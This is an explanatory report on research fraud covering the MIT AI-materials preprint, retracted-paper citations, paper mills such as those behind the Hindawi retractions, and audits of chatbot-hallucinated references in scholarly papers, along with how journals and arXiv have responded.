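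MIT also had trouble getting the paper withdrawn. It understood that only authors could ask arXiv, which hosts the preprint, to withdraw a paper, and it had told Toner-Rodgers to do so. Because he had not made the request, MIT wrote to arXiv itself and asked the site to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper, but the journal had not published it and so had nothing to retract.

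### What outsiders and reviewers could check

Critics of the *Lancet* paper could compare its numbers with government death counts. The MIT preprint named no company, so readers had no public record to check. Its readers, most of them economists, could only judge whether its account of a laboratory was believable.

A materials scientist would have been better placed. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), a blog post by one, argues that very few American companies have a thousand people looking for new materials, and that those companies would not divide the work so evenly between metals, biological materials and other types. Toner-Rodgers also claimed to have measured each material's novelty by comparing the positions of its atoms with those in known materials. That is difficult even for specialists, and a single score makes little sense for both an alloy and a polymer. The resulting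 graph closely resembled one in a drug development paper he cited. Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a real workplace experiment. However, the post appeared on the day of MIT's statement, and its writer admits seeing the press coverage months earlier without reading the preprint.

Changes between drafts were another possible clue for his supervisors, though numbers in honest drafts change too. Dugan and Lahart compared two drafts and found that the scientists worked in 421 teams in the April 2024 version but 221 in the September version. The share of idea generation that AI had taken over fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%.

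Peer review did not stop either study. The *Lancet* paper had passed it, and the signatories of the open letter asked the journal to publish the reviewers' comments. Toner-Rodgers said on his website that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* had invited him to revise and resubmit, which often precedes publication. Reviewers mostly judge whether the methods suit the data and whether the conclusions follow, and they rarely check that the data exist. The blog post's writer thought Toner-Rodgers's paper would have passed review if it had attracted less attention, because an economics journal might not have noticed the errors about materials.

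After the Surgisphere retractions, Elizabeth Loder, an editor at The BMJ, argued for data sharing and for publishing signed reviews alongside papers. MIT's economists have discussed looking at students' raw data. Sharing or checking data would make forgery more laborious, because invented records have to be consistent in far more ways than a table of averages, but a determined forger could still invent them. Contacting the supposed source is easier and probably more effective. A call to a few of the hospitals, or a letter to the company from someone other than the student, might have exposed either study before publication. The Good Science Project suggests asking every researcher with private data where it came from, much as a mortgage lender asks every borrower about the deposit, so that nobody is singled out.

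Few studies get the attention that these two did. An invented dataset in a little-read journal may never meet an Elkan or a Watson.

### Citations after retraction

*The Lancet* also retracted and replaced an editorial that accompanied the hydroxychloroquine study and warned of the drug's risks to the heart. Retraction Watch's *A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial* (2020) reports that one of the editorial's two writers, Christian Funck-Brentano, received aggressive messages as the controversy grew. The journal could correct its editorial but could not control what other people cited.

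The retracted study had 1,872 citations by 6 February 2025, according to Joëts and Mignon. It was retracted only thirteen days after publication, so nearly all of those citations must have appeared after the retraction, although some were probably written before it.

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) lists an earlier sample of 200 citations to two retracted Covid-19 papers, probably the Surgisphere pair. Just under half acknowledged the retraction. If the same proportion held for all 1,872 works citing the *Lancet* study, roughly a thousand would be citing it without a warning.

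That is still far better than usual. Hsiao and Schneider searched open-access biomedical articles for sentences citing any of 7,813 retracted papers, and counted only citations made after the calendar year of the retraction. Their result is in the last row:

| Retracted work | Citations examined | Acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 95 (48%) |
| One Covid-19 paper | 214 | 81 (38%) |
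| Wakefield's vaccine paper, cited 2005–2010 | 322 | 123 (38%) |
| Wakefield's vaccine paper, cited 2011–2018 | 502 | 360 (72%) |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 37 (5%) |
| Biomedical papers in general | 13,252 | 722 (5%) |

The last row counts sentences, so an article that mentions the retraction elsewhere could still appear to ignore it. But the gap is too wide for that to be the main explanation. Authors mostly acknowledge retractions they have heard about in the news. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism is perhaps the most notorious retracted paper. *The Lancet* retracted it partly in 2004 and fully in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that only 10 of the 57 works citing it in 2004 noted the partial retraction, whereas 54 of 61 in 2018 noted the partial or full retraction.

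The effect of retraction on citations is harder to establish. In *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, 621 of the 792 retracted papers with any citations received at least one after the retraction, and about 30% received more after it than before. But a paper retracted early has had little time to collect citations beforehand, so this comparison can mislead. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study that compared equal periods before and after retraction and found that citations fell for 240 of 250 papers. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, the median number of citations fell from four before retraction to one afterwards. Papers with "retraction" added to their titles were cited no less than papers without it, so clearer labelling may not be enough.

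False results can also spread without anyone citing the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of 35 articles that repeated a paper's methods or results after its retraction. Of the 161 works that cited those articles, 23 relied on the retracted information without citing the original, so a search for citations of the retracted paper would have missed them.

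## Paper mills and mass retractions

The forged images and invented data described so far came mostly from people trying to publish their own studies. Paper mills make fake papers for other people, often in batches, and retracting one of these papers doesn't stop the business. But papers made in bulk resemble each other, so an investigator who recognises one can often find dozens more.

### How the trade works

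Paper mills sell to people who need publications for a job or a promotion and have little chance of producing them. *Is Hindawi “well-positioned for revitalization?”* (Zhang, 2023) reports a sleuth's account that many customers in the Chinese market work at community colleges, polytechnics and non-teaching hospitals. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China, in which 46.7% of respondents admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write them, or writing them for others.

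Paper mill customers usually buy a place on a paper's author list. Anna Abalkina, a social scientist at the Free University of Berlin who studies paper mills, told The New York Times (2025) that a place costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. The mill may buy the manuscript from a dishonest scientist or write it in house. It can sell each place to a different person, so the listed authors sometimes come from several countries and have no obvious reason to work together. Some mills also sell citations.

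The mill then has to get the paper into a journal, preferably one indexed in Web of Science or Scopus, because many employers give no credit for papers outside these databases. Some mills bribe editors. Others use brokers, such as the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), an Indian business whose website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Using archived copies of the site, Richardson and colleagues found that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One of the journals, on HIV care, had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

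Mills have also used special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme run by a guest editor from outside the journal. Hindawi (2023), the publisher that suffered most from this method, described the steps in a white paper. The mill invents or steals a researcher's identity, or pays a real researcher, and proposes a special issue with a theme broad enough to admit almost anything. It writes papers that look sound to non-experts and pads them with irrelevant citations. It submits them under real or fake names and supplies its own peer reviewers. During review, it may sell more places on the author lists. The guest editor then accepts the papers, and the customers pay.

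Paper mills working at this scale leave traces. To get past plagiarism checkers, they run copied text through software that replaces words with rough synonyms, which turned "false positive" into "bogus upside" in one paper. Sleuths look for these substitutions, which they call tortured phrases. They also look for e-mail addresses from universities where none of the authors works, and for the same irrelevant citations across many papers.

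Reused images link the papers in a batch even more clearly. Richardson and colleagues used PubPeer reports of duplicated images to connect every pair of papers that shared a picture. The resulting network had 2,213 papers and 4,188 links in 20 separate clusters, the largest containing 622 papers. Papers that shared images usually came out at about the same time and from the same publisher. Most likely, a mill builds a stock of images, makes a batch of papers from it and places the batch through editors who cooperate. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers.

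### Hindawi

The London publisher Hindawi ran more than 200 free-to-read journals and charged authors a fee for each article. Wiley, a much larger American publisher, announced on 5 January 2021 that it was buying Hindawi for $298 million (*Wiley Announces the Acquisition of Hindawi*, 2021). Hindawi's 2020 revenue was $40 million, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley buys open access publisher for $298 million*, so the price made sense only if the business grew.

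Much of the growth came from special issues, which researchers volunteered to edit. Hindawi collected its fee whether an article was good or bad. Nick Wise, one of the sleuths who exposed the problem, argued in *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (Times Higher Education) that publishers do not treat explosive growth as a warning sign because growth is their business model.

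The fraud started before the sale, in 2020 according to *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* in the newsletter jamesclaims. From 2021, sleuths posted thousands of comments on PubPeer about Hindawi's special issues, some posting more than 100 in a day. They found papers that made no sense and papers unrelated to the special issues they appeared in. An article on political education in the Chinese Communist Party had appeared in a special issue about AI in healthcare, after being submitted and peer reviewed on the same day.

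Hindawi's own inquiry began in April 2022, when a chief editor raised concerns about a single special issue. Staff noticed suspicious reviewers and then found the same people in other journals. They could see evidence that outsiders couldn't, including duplicated text in reviews and reviewers who returned their reports extremely quickly. On 28 September 2022, Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reported that the publisher would retract 511 papers from 16 journals. Sleuths had by then attributed almost 6,000 Hindawi papers from 2021 and 2022 to mills, more than ten times as many, according to For Better Science's *OA publishers Hindawi vs. Frontiers* (2023).

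In its white paper, Hindawi mentions its own staff first and says independent researchers noticed the signs "around this time". The PubPeer comments show that some of them had noticed much earlier. In October 2022 Hindawi had thanked Wise and the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop for helping it expand the investigation.

The company says it paused all special issues on 14 October 2022, but Zhang found that articles in them kept appearing through January 2023. The first retractions came out on 16 November 2022. Counting from the 2021 comments, the sanction lag was between one and two years for the first papers. It was longer for most of the rest, which Hindawi retracted in batches of about 500 from May 2023. In one case, it retracted nine articles from a special issue on dentistry but kept publishing new, off-topic ones in the same issue.

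Once it started, Hindawi moved faster than journals usually do. It retracted over 8,000 papers in 2023. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) describes this as more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year. By May 2024, Wiley's total over two years had passed 11,300, according to NAICU's *Flood of Fake Science Forces Multiple Journal Closures* (2024). Wiley had assigned 200 editorial staff to check papers by hand. More importantly, Hindawi had changed what it needed to prove. Journals normally investigate papers one at a time and try to establish what the authors did. Hindawi instead asked whether someone had manipulated the publishing process, and it chose the first 511 papers based on the reviewers' activity alone. This avoided thousands of disputes with authors, though it probably also swept in some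 honest papers that had gone to corrupt reviewers.

The pause cost Wiley $9 million in revenue in a single quarter. Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023) reported that the company expected to lose $35–40 million over the financial year and would drop the Hindawi name. The expected loss was about as large as Hindawi's entire revenue in 2020. It was bearable for Wiley, at under 4% of the research division's $1,043 million revenue for the same financial year (*Wiley Reports Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2024 Results*, 2024). Wiley closed four of the worst affected journals in 2023 and 19 more former Hindawi titles in 2024. According to *Nineteen journals shut down by Wiley following delisting and paper mill problems* (King, 2024), Wiley said the later closures were normal business practice.

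Other publishers have had to retract papers in bulk too. In 2022 IOP Publishing announced nearly 500 retractions and PLOS over 100. A single journal at Sage has since passed 1,500 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *A new journal record*.

### How fast the trade is growing

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the whole paper mill trade. They combined experts' lists of suspected mill products into a corpus of 32,786 papers and compared it with 47,387 retraction records and 105,325 papers with PubPeer comments.

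They also tested whether particular editors were accepting the bad papers. PLOS ONE, a very large journal covering all sciences, names the editor who handled each article. It had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702. For each of 18,329 editors, the team used the journal's retraction rate in each year to calculate how many retractions to expect by chance. If 0.25% of a year's papers are retracted, an editor who accepted 100 of them would be expected to have 0.25 retractions, and ten would be very unlikely to be chance. With thousands of editors, a few will look suspicious by accident, so the team set its threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged editors to 5%. It repeated the test with PubPeer comments, then looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often.

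The tests flagged 45 editors, or 0.25% of PLOS ONE's total. They had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Roughly 212 of the 3,600 articles they handled were retracted (5.9%), compared with about 0.18% of those handled by other editors. Of the 45, 25 had also written papers that the journal retracted. Between 2020 and 2023, one group of editors in four countries sent most of their own submissions to one another.

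The 30.2% figure probably exaggerates the concentration a little. Many of the 45 editors drew attention because of their retractions, and once a journal suspects an editor, it looks harder at everything that editor accepted. But a thirtyfold difference is far too large to come from that alone, so a journal could probably stop much of the fraud by removing a few dozen editors.

The growth rates are the study's most alarming result. The last column below follows from the doubling times:

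| Papers per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill products | 1.5 years | 10.1-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 2.9-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 2.6-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

If *R*₀ is the ratio of suspected mill papers to retracted papers today, the ratio after *t* years is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × 2^(*t*/1.5 − *t*/3.3) = *R*₀ × 2^(*t*/2.75).

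The ratio of suspected paper mill papers to retractions doubles every 2.75 years. At that rate, a field that now has two suspected mill papers for every retraction will have about seven for every retraction in five years.

Mill papers as a share of all papers would grow faster still, doubling every 20 months. Richardson told Chemistry World, in *Uncovering the fraudsters and their schemes responsible for polluting the scientific literature*, that more than half of each year's studies could be fraudulent within a decade. At that rate of doubling, a share of 1% would pass 50% in about nine and a half years. But mills have a limited number of possible customers, and such exponential growth has to slow well before mill papers make up most of the literature.

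The corpus is also a weak basis for a forecast. It contains only papers that people looked for and found, and sleuths have searched some fields much harder than others. There is no standard definition of a paper mill, and some of the flagged editors may have been doing favours for friends. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that organised fraud may always have been widespread and that only the search for it may have grown. Their projections are based on trends up to 2020, before most of the Hindawi scandal.

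To check whether some fields are worse than others, they compared six areas of research on RNA and related tools. Journals corrected errors at similar rates in all six, which suggests that readers were scrutinising them about equally. But retractions peaked at around 4% for studies of microRNA and cancer and stayed near 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Richardson suspects that mills prefer subjects where they can reuse a template and change only the molecule and the disease.

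Nobody knows how much has gone unnoticed. Amaral's team used a model of how quickly suspicious papers come to light to estimate that the true number of mill papers may be 100 times the number it had identified, The New York Times reported. That would mean about 3 million papers, a single-digit percentage of the literature from the past two or three decades. STM (2026), the publishers' trade association, counts 5.7 million papers for 2024 alone. The estimate is not absurd, given that some publishers think up to one in seven of the manuscripts they receive comes from a mill.

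Hindawi's retractions provide a rough check on the multiplier. Its staff, who had access to the review records, retracted about twice as many papers as sleuths had counted. Sleuths had searched Hindawi unusually thoroughly, so the multiplier must be higher elsewhere, but a factor of 100 still looks like a guess.

### Are more retractions good news?

McIntosh, Aquarius and Bishop (2025), three experienced sleuths, argue in *Does the glut of retractions mean science is in crisis?* that the rise in retractions is a necessary course correction and a reassurance that science still corrects itself. They wrote six months before the study by Richardson and colleagues, but their argument applies to it. A field that retracted nothing would have a spotless record but no way of removing fake papers. The three also cite Hindawi as proof that publishers act when their brands are at stake.

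The number of retractions can rise every year while the literature gets worse, because journals are not retracting a growing share of the fake papers. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted 8,589 of 29,956 suspected mill papers, or 28.7%, and they expect the share to settle at around 25%.

The number of retractions has not risen every year. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, counted over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, over 9,000 in 2024 and over 5,000 in the first eight months of 2025. Hindawi accounts for most of the peak and therefore for much of the decline. In 2023, for the first time since a burst of conference retractions around 2010, most retractions came in batches of more than ten. Annual totals now depend heavily on when one or two publishers retract papers in bulk, which makes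 them a poor guide to the amount of fraud.

Paper mills and corrupt peer review are still the main reason for retractions. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*, a post by the publisher MDPI, attributes 43% of retractions in 2025 to them, 23% to manipulated citations and 15% to faulty images or data. MDPI classified each paper by its most serious fault, so the split depends partly on judgement.

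Singer (2025) offers a more practical reply in *Confronting the inevitable*. He points out that software could run the same network analysis on every new manuscript before publication and check for implausible ties between authors and editors, strange citations and recycled images. He compares retractions, delistings and frozen grants to an immune system that is slow but "ruthless once activated".

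The idea is sound as far as editors are concerned. A publisher already knows who handled and reviewed every paper, and the PLOS ONE results show how much that information can reveal. Outsiders seldom have it, because few journals name the handling editor. Richardson and colleagues also needed years of retractions and PubPeer comments to run their tests, and most of those began with unpaid volunteers. Such software would catch a ring sooner, but somebody would still have to find the ring's first few bad papers.

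### Penalties on journals, buyers and sellers

Delisting is the heaviest penalty a journal faces. When a database drops a journal, its papers stop counting towards many authors' promotions, and submissions fall. In February 2023 the Directory of Open Access Journals removed thirteen Hindawi titles. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, removed nineteen on 20 March. Those nineteen had published half of Hindawi's articles in 2022, according to a blog at George Washington University. Wiley named the delistings as one cause of its lost revenue.

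But databases use this penalty sparingly. Web of Science and Scopus each delist on the order of a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers. Scopus later dropped a third of its journals that ARDA was advertising in 2020, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. Brokers adapt quickly to delisting. In May 2021 ARDA took a group of delisted journals off its website and soon replaced them with new ones.

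The usual penalty for buyers is losing the paper. In Richardson (2025), *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, the study's lead author uses a simple game to explain why this deters so few of them. Five players have $10 each, and whatever they pay into a common pot grows by half before all five share it equally. If everyone pays in, each makes a profit of $5. If one player keeps the $10, the pot pays out $12 to each player, so the four who contributed each make $2 and the cheat makes $12. Honest players notice, and contributions dwindle unless cheating is punished.

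Retraction is a weak deterrent when it is unlikely. If journals retract only one mill paper in four, and retraction is the only penalty, it would deter a buyer only if losing the paper hurt more than four times as much as having it helped. A buyer who has already used the paper to get promoted may hardly be hurt at all. Amaral would like temporary publishing bans, including for prominent scientists who put their names to work they haven't checked.

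Hindawi banned the editors and reviewers it identified and promised to contact their institutions where appropriate, but such measures can punish the wrong person. When Bishop complained about a guest editor who had approved nonsense at two journals, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University investigated and concluded that someone had stolen its student's identity. Hindawi still published another article under the impostor's editorship in March 2023.

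The sellers are the hardest to punish. Richardson and colleagues list science's formal punishments as fines, exclusion from grants, lost contracts, retraction and delisting, but a company that sells papers has no grant, university post or journal of its own to lose. Prosecutors could do more, but only if they knew whom to charge, and Hindawi admits in its white paper that the companies behind the advertisements are difficult to identify. A ring banned by one publisher may also just move to another. In June 2024, ARDA, which has operated under its own name on a public website, was advertising involvement in more than 4,565 publications.

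### What language models changed

The paper mill trade was already growing fast before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, six weeks after Hindawi's pause. The growth rates above come from earlier papers. Mills were using crude paraphrasing software, and the resulting nonsense passed peer review because they had arranged for reviewers to let it through.

The effect since then is difficult to measure. Zhou and colleagues link 2,100 retractions, apparently from 2024 and 2025, to AI-generated content. However, this category includes both text that journals attributed to a language model and tortured phrases, which older software also produces. Many of the papers retracted in those years were probably older, too. The total therefore does not measure the number of papers that mills now write with chatbots.

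Generative AI will weaken some of the clues that sleuths use to find fake papers. A language model can reword a stolen paragraph without turning "false positive" into "bogus upside", so searches for such phrases, which are among the sleuths' best, will gradually stop working. Hindawi wrote in December 2023 that no reliable method existed for detecting text from large language models. Searches for duplicate images miss AI-generated ones, so sleuths will also be able to link fewer papers through shared pictures. However, chatbots leave a new clue when they cite works that don't exist.

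Publishers have responded by checking more manuscripts before review. On its *FQ4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), Wiley described a service with six tools, including ones that look for similarity to known mill papers, odd phrases and AI-written text, and one that checks researchers' identities. The identity check may stay useful the longest, because better prose does not hide a guest editor who does not exist, or two dozen authors who always send their papers to the same three people.

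Chatbots could also change who commits the fraud. A doctor who needs one publication can now draft a plausible paper without a mill, and that paper would share no images, editors or co-authors with any batch of mill papers. Mills might then lose customers and concentrate on selling acceptance, which a chatbot can't provide. No reliable count yet shows whether this is happening.

In Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise*, Richardson argues that a system unable to deal with existing fraud is certainly not ready for generative AI. He worries that future models will be trained on fake papers and then help to write more. Publishers' archives are already going into training data. In June 2024, Wiley told investors about a $21 million deal to supply a technology company with teaching and research material.

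## Invented references in research papers

A hallucinated reference is a citation, produced by a language model, to a work that does not exist. Early in 2026 Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. But the reference listed the work as published in *Nature*, where the preprint had never appeared, and the DOI (the permanent code that identifies a paper online) did not lead to the preprint. According to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), one of the dental paper's authors explained that the reference was a corrupted suggestion from a chatbot.

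### How a model invents a reference

A language model generates text a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. It cannot look up references unless a developer has connected it to a search engine. A famous paper appears so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is usually its real title. On an obscure subject, the most likely continuation may be an invented reference that combines a surname from the field, some of the field's usual title words and a suitable journal.

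Naddaf and Quill examine one such blend of real and invented details, a reference to a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session treatments in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first listed author has published on such treatments for teenagers, and the other two have written papers with her. The volume number matches the year, and the DOI begins like the journal's real DOIs.

In one experiment, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were invented, and 45% of the genuine ones contained errors. Other experiments between 2023 and 2025 found rates of up to 91.4%. These rates are for raw output that no author has checked. Authors can also get false references when they only ask a chatbot to format a reference list, because it may reword titles or change DOIs.

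A reader can check a reference by clicking the DOI, looking at the journal issue and searching the web, without laboratory records or any knowledge of the subject. When a colleague could not find two works cited in an article on bowel surgery, Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, opened the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. Twelve of the surgery article's 14 references turned out not to exist.

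### Two audits

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, the latest from August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. The team took a random tenth of the recent PubMed Central articles.

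The team first searched two open databases for each title, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed news articles and other non-academic items and re-read titles that software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team searched Google Scholar for the rest. A title with no entry of its own there still counted as real if at least three other papers cited it.

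Some of the references that failed every step were genuine works in obscure or foreign-language journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Let *ε*ₜ be the rise in the unmatched share by month *t*, adjusted for changes in which journals people cite, and let *R*ₜ be the number of references that month. The estimated number of hallucinated references is

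*N*ₜ = *R*ₜ × *ε*ₜ.

Suppose 0.3% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.7% are unmatched now. In a month with a million references, 7,000 would be unmatched, and the estimated number of hallucinated references would be the increase, 1,000,000 × 0.004 = 4,000. The method does not identify which of the 7,000 are hallucinated. To test the estimates, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the share they judged to be fake broadly agreed with the estimates.

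By August 2025, the share of references that were hallucinated had reached 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. The team estimates that the four collections had 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, with the last four months projected from the trend.

The steepest rise in hallucinated references began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI tools that gather citations automatically came into use at that time. Papers whose abstracts looked more AI-written had more hallucinated references.

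In most of the affected papers, only a small part of the reference list is suspect. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. The authors tend to be inexperienced, but this has changed for last authors on affected arXiv papers. Before 2023, they had published 62% fewer papers than comparable authors, but by 2025 they were publishing about as much.

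Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the hallucinated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who often look at little more than the title and abstract. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

The second figure covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any preprint that an editor turned down because of its references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker, told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published papers. He takes this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of them. Both findings could be right if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom check the references in those they accept. A rejected author can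 also send the same manuscript to a less careful journal.

The second audit appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references from 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They compared the references with four databases and used an AI system to distinguish invented references from formatting differences. Practical Neurology and ThePrint (2026) report 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, probably the same number with two digits swapped.

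Topaz's team found that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, called the findings serious but said the letter left out considerable detail about the method. The team had validated its AI system on 500 records.

### Why the two counts are so far apart

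Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, but their totals are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years.

| | Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central only | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 19.2 million, from a 10% sample of papers | 97.1 million, from all open-access papers |
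| Left out | References without a title, non-academic works | References without a PubMed identifier |
| What counts as invented | Rise in unmatched titles since November 2022 | A reference found in none of four databases |
| Rate per reference | 0.27% in August 2025 (1 in 370) | About 0.008% in 2025 (1 in 12,500) |

Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper and found fabricated ones in one paper in 458. The affected papers had an average of 1.44 fabricated references each. These published totals imply that about 0.008% of all references checked were fabricated, or 1.44 / (458 × 39). The share of papers affected, about 0.22%, is roughly thirty times as high.

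Most of it probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out. The team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index gives to each paper it lists, and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so it could enter the audit only if a person or software had attached a real paper's number to it. One reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers' software does this by accident when it looks for the nearest match. The same reader found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for reference lists in which "Doe J" and "Smith J" were co-authors.

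The definitions differ too. Zhao's method will probably count a reference to a real paper as hallucinated if a chatbot has reworded the title heavily enough, whereas Topaz's team classed a reference as an ordinary error if it matched a real publication. Zhao's baseline could also be slightly off if authors now cite more unindexed work for reasons unrelated to AI, although the students' searches suggest the effect is small.

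A third count is closer to Zhao's. *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn from five large publishers, and reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and the reporters could not be sure about the other 13. Even if none of the publications outside those 100 had invented references, about 1.6% of the sample was affected, or one in 62. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 would be affected. The true rate of invented references in medical papers is therefore probably several times what Topaz's team reported.

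### Have publishers acted?

When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the flagged papers. Topaz later put the figure at 98.4%, which means about 45 papers had been corrected or retracted.

The team's yearly rates imply that three quarters of the 2,810 papers came out in 2025 or 2026 and so were less than fourteen months old, assuming PubMed Central took in articles at a steady pace. Retractions usually take longer than that. As far as the audit shows, nobody had publicly flagged most of these papers before, so the sanction lag had hardly begun. The 98% is mainly evidence that journals were not finding hallucinated references by themselves.

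By the same calculation, about 280 of the flagged papers were published in 2023. Even if all 45 actions had involved those papers, about 84% of them would have gone at least two years without any action.

Once somebody complains, a journal can act fairly fast. Cabanac reported the dentistry paper on PubPeer in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March to cite his actual preprint. In May the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors and deputy editor. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for an explanation, found it inadequate and retracted the editorial on 12 November, about six months after publication. But somebody had noticed and pursued both cases, and the publisher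 only had to ask the authors for their sources.

A correction also doesn't remove the invented title from everywhere it has spread. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that entries for nonexistent publications have multiplied since 2024. An author who searches for a hallucinated title may find it listed there and copy the reference. Zhao and colleagues' method would count the work as real once three papers had cited it.

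### Retract or correct?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of the medical journals *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued in a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They wrote that authors take responsibility for everything in a paper and that retractions might make others check their references.

David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract a paper depends on how much the invented reference supports the results. Topaz agrees, and would retract a paper whose conclusions rest on invented works, such as one in his audit where 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. But 91% of the flagged papers had only one or two such references, and he thinks a correction is more proportionate when those are incidental.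 He said many are probably honest mistakes by people who didn't check a chatbot's output.

Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University have proposed a more precise test for misconduct, based on whether the invented reference serves as data. In a review article or a study of citation patterns, the cited papers are the data, so inventing one that supports the findings amounts to inventing data. Review articles in Topaz's audit had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. In a laboratory study, by contrast, a false reference in the introduction may not affect the result, though Hosseini would still require a public correction.

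Retraction is not a punishment under COPE's guidelines, which supports Resnik and Topaz's position over that of Bauchner and Rivara, who want it partly as a deterrent. A better argument for strictness is that a hallucinated reference is evidence that the rest of the paper may be unreliable, because the author cannot have read a work that does not exist. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, asked *Nature* what else such authors had failed to check. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, says hallucinated references more often than not reflect wider problems with a paper, although some authors can show that, for example, a translation tool introduced the error.

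Cabanac wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper, which would partly satisfy both sides.

Any rule that requires a separate inquiry for each paper will be hard to apply at this scale. If *Nature*'s estimate is right, retracting every 2025 paper with an invalid reference would take nearly eight times as many notices as journals issued in 2023, the peak year for retractions.

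### ArXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026 Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples, 404 Media reported, were hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as a note to fill in the real numbers. When the ban ends, these authors can post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. ArXiv had penalised such authors before, but it had no standard sanction. Dietterich said it was publicising the new one as a deterrent.

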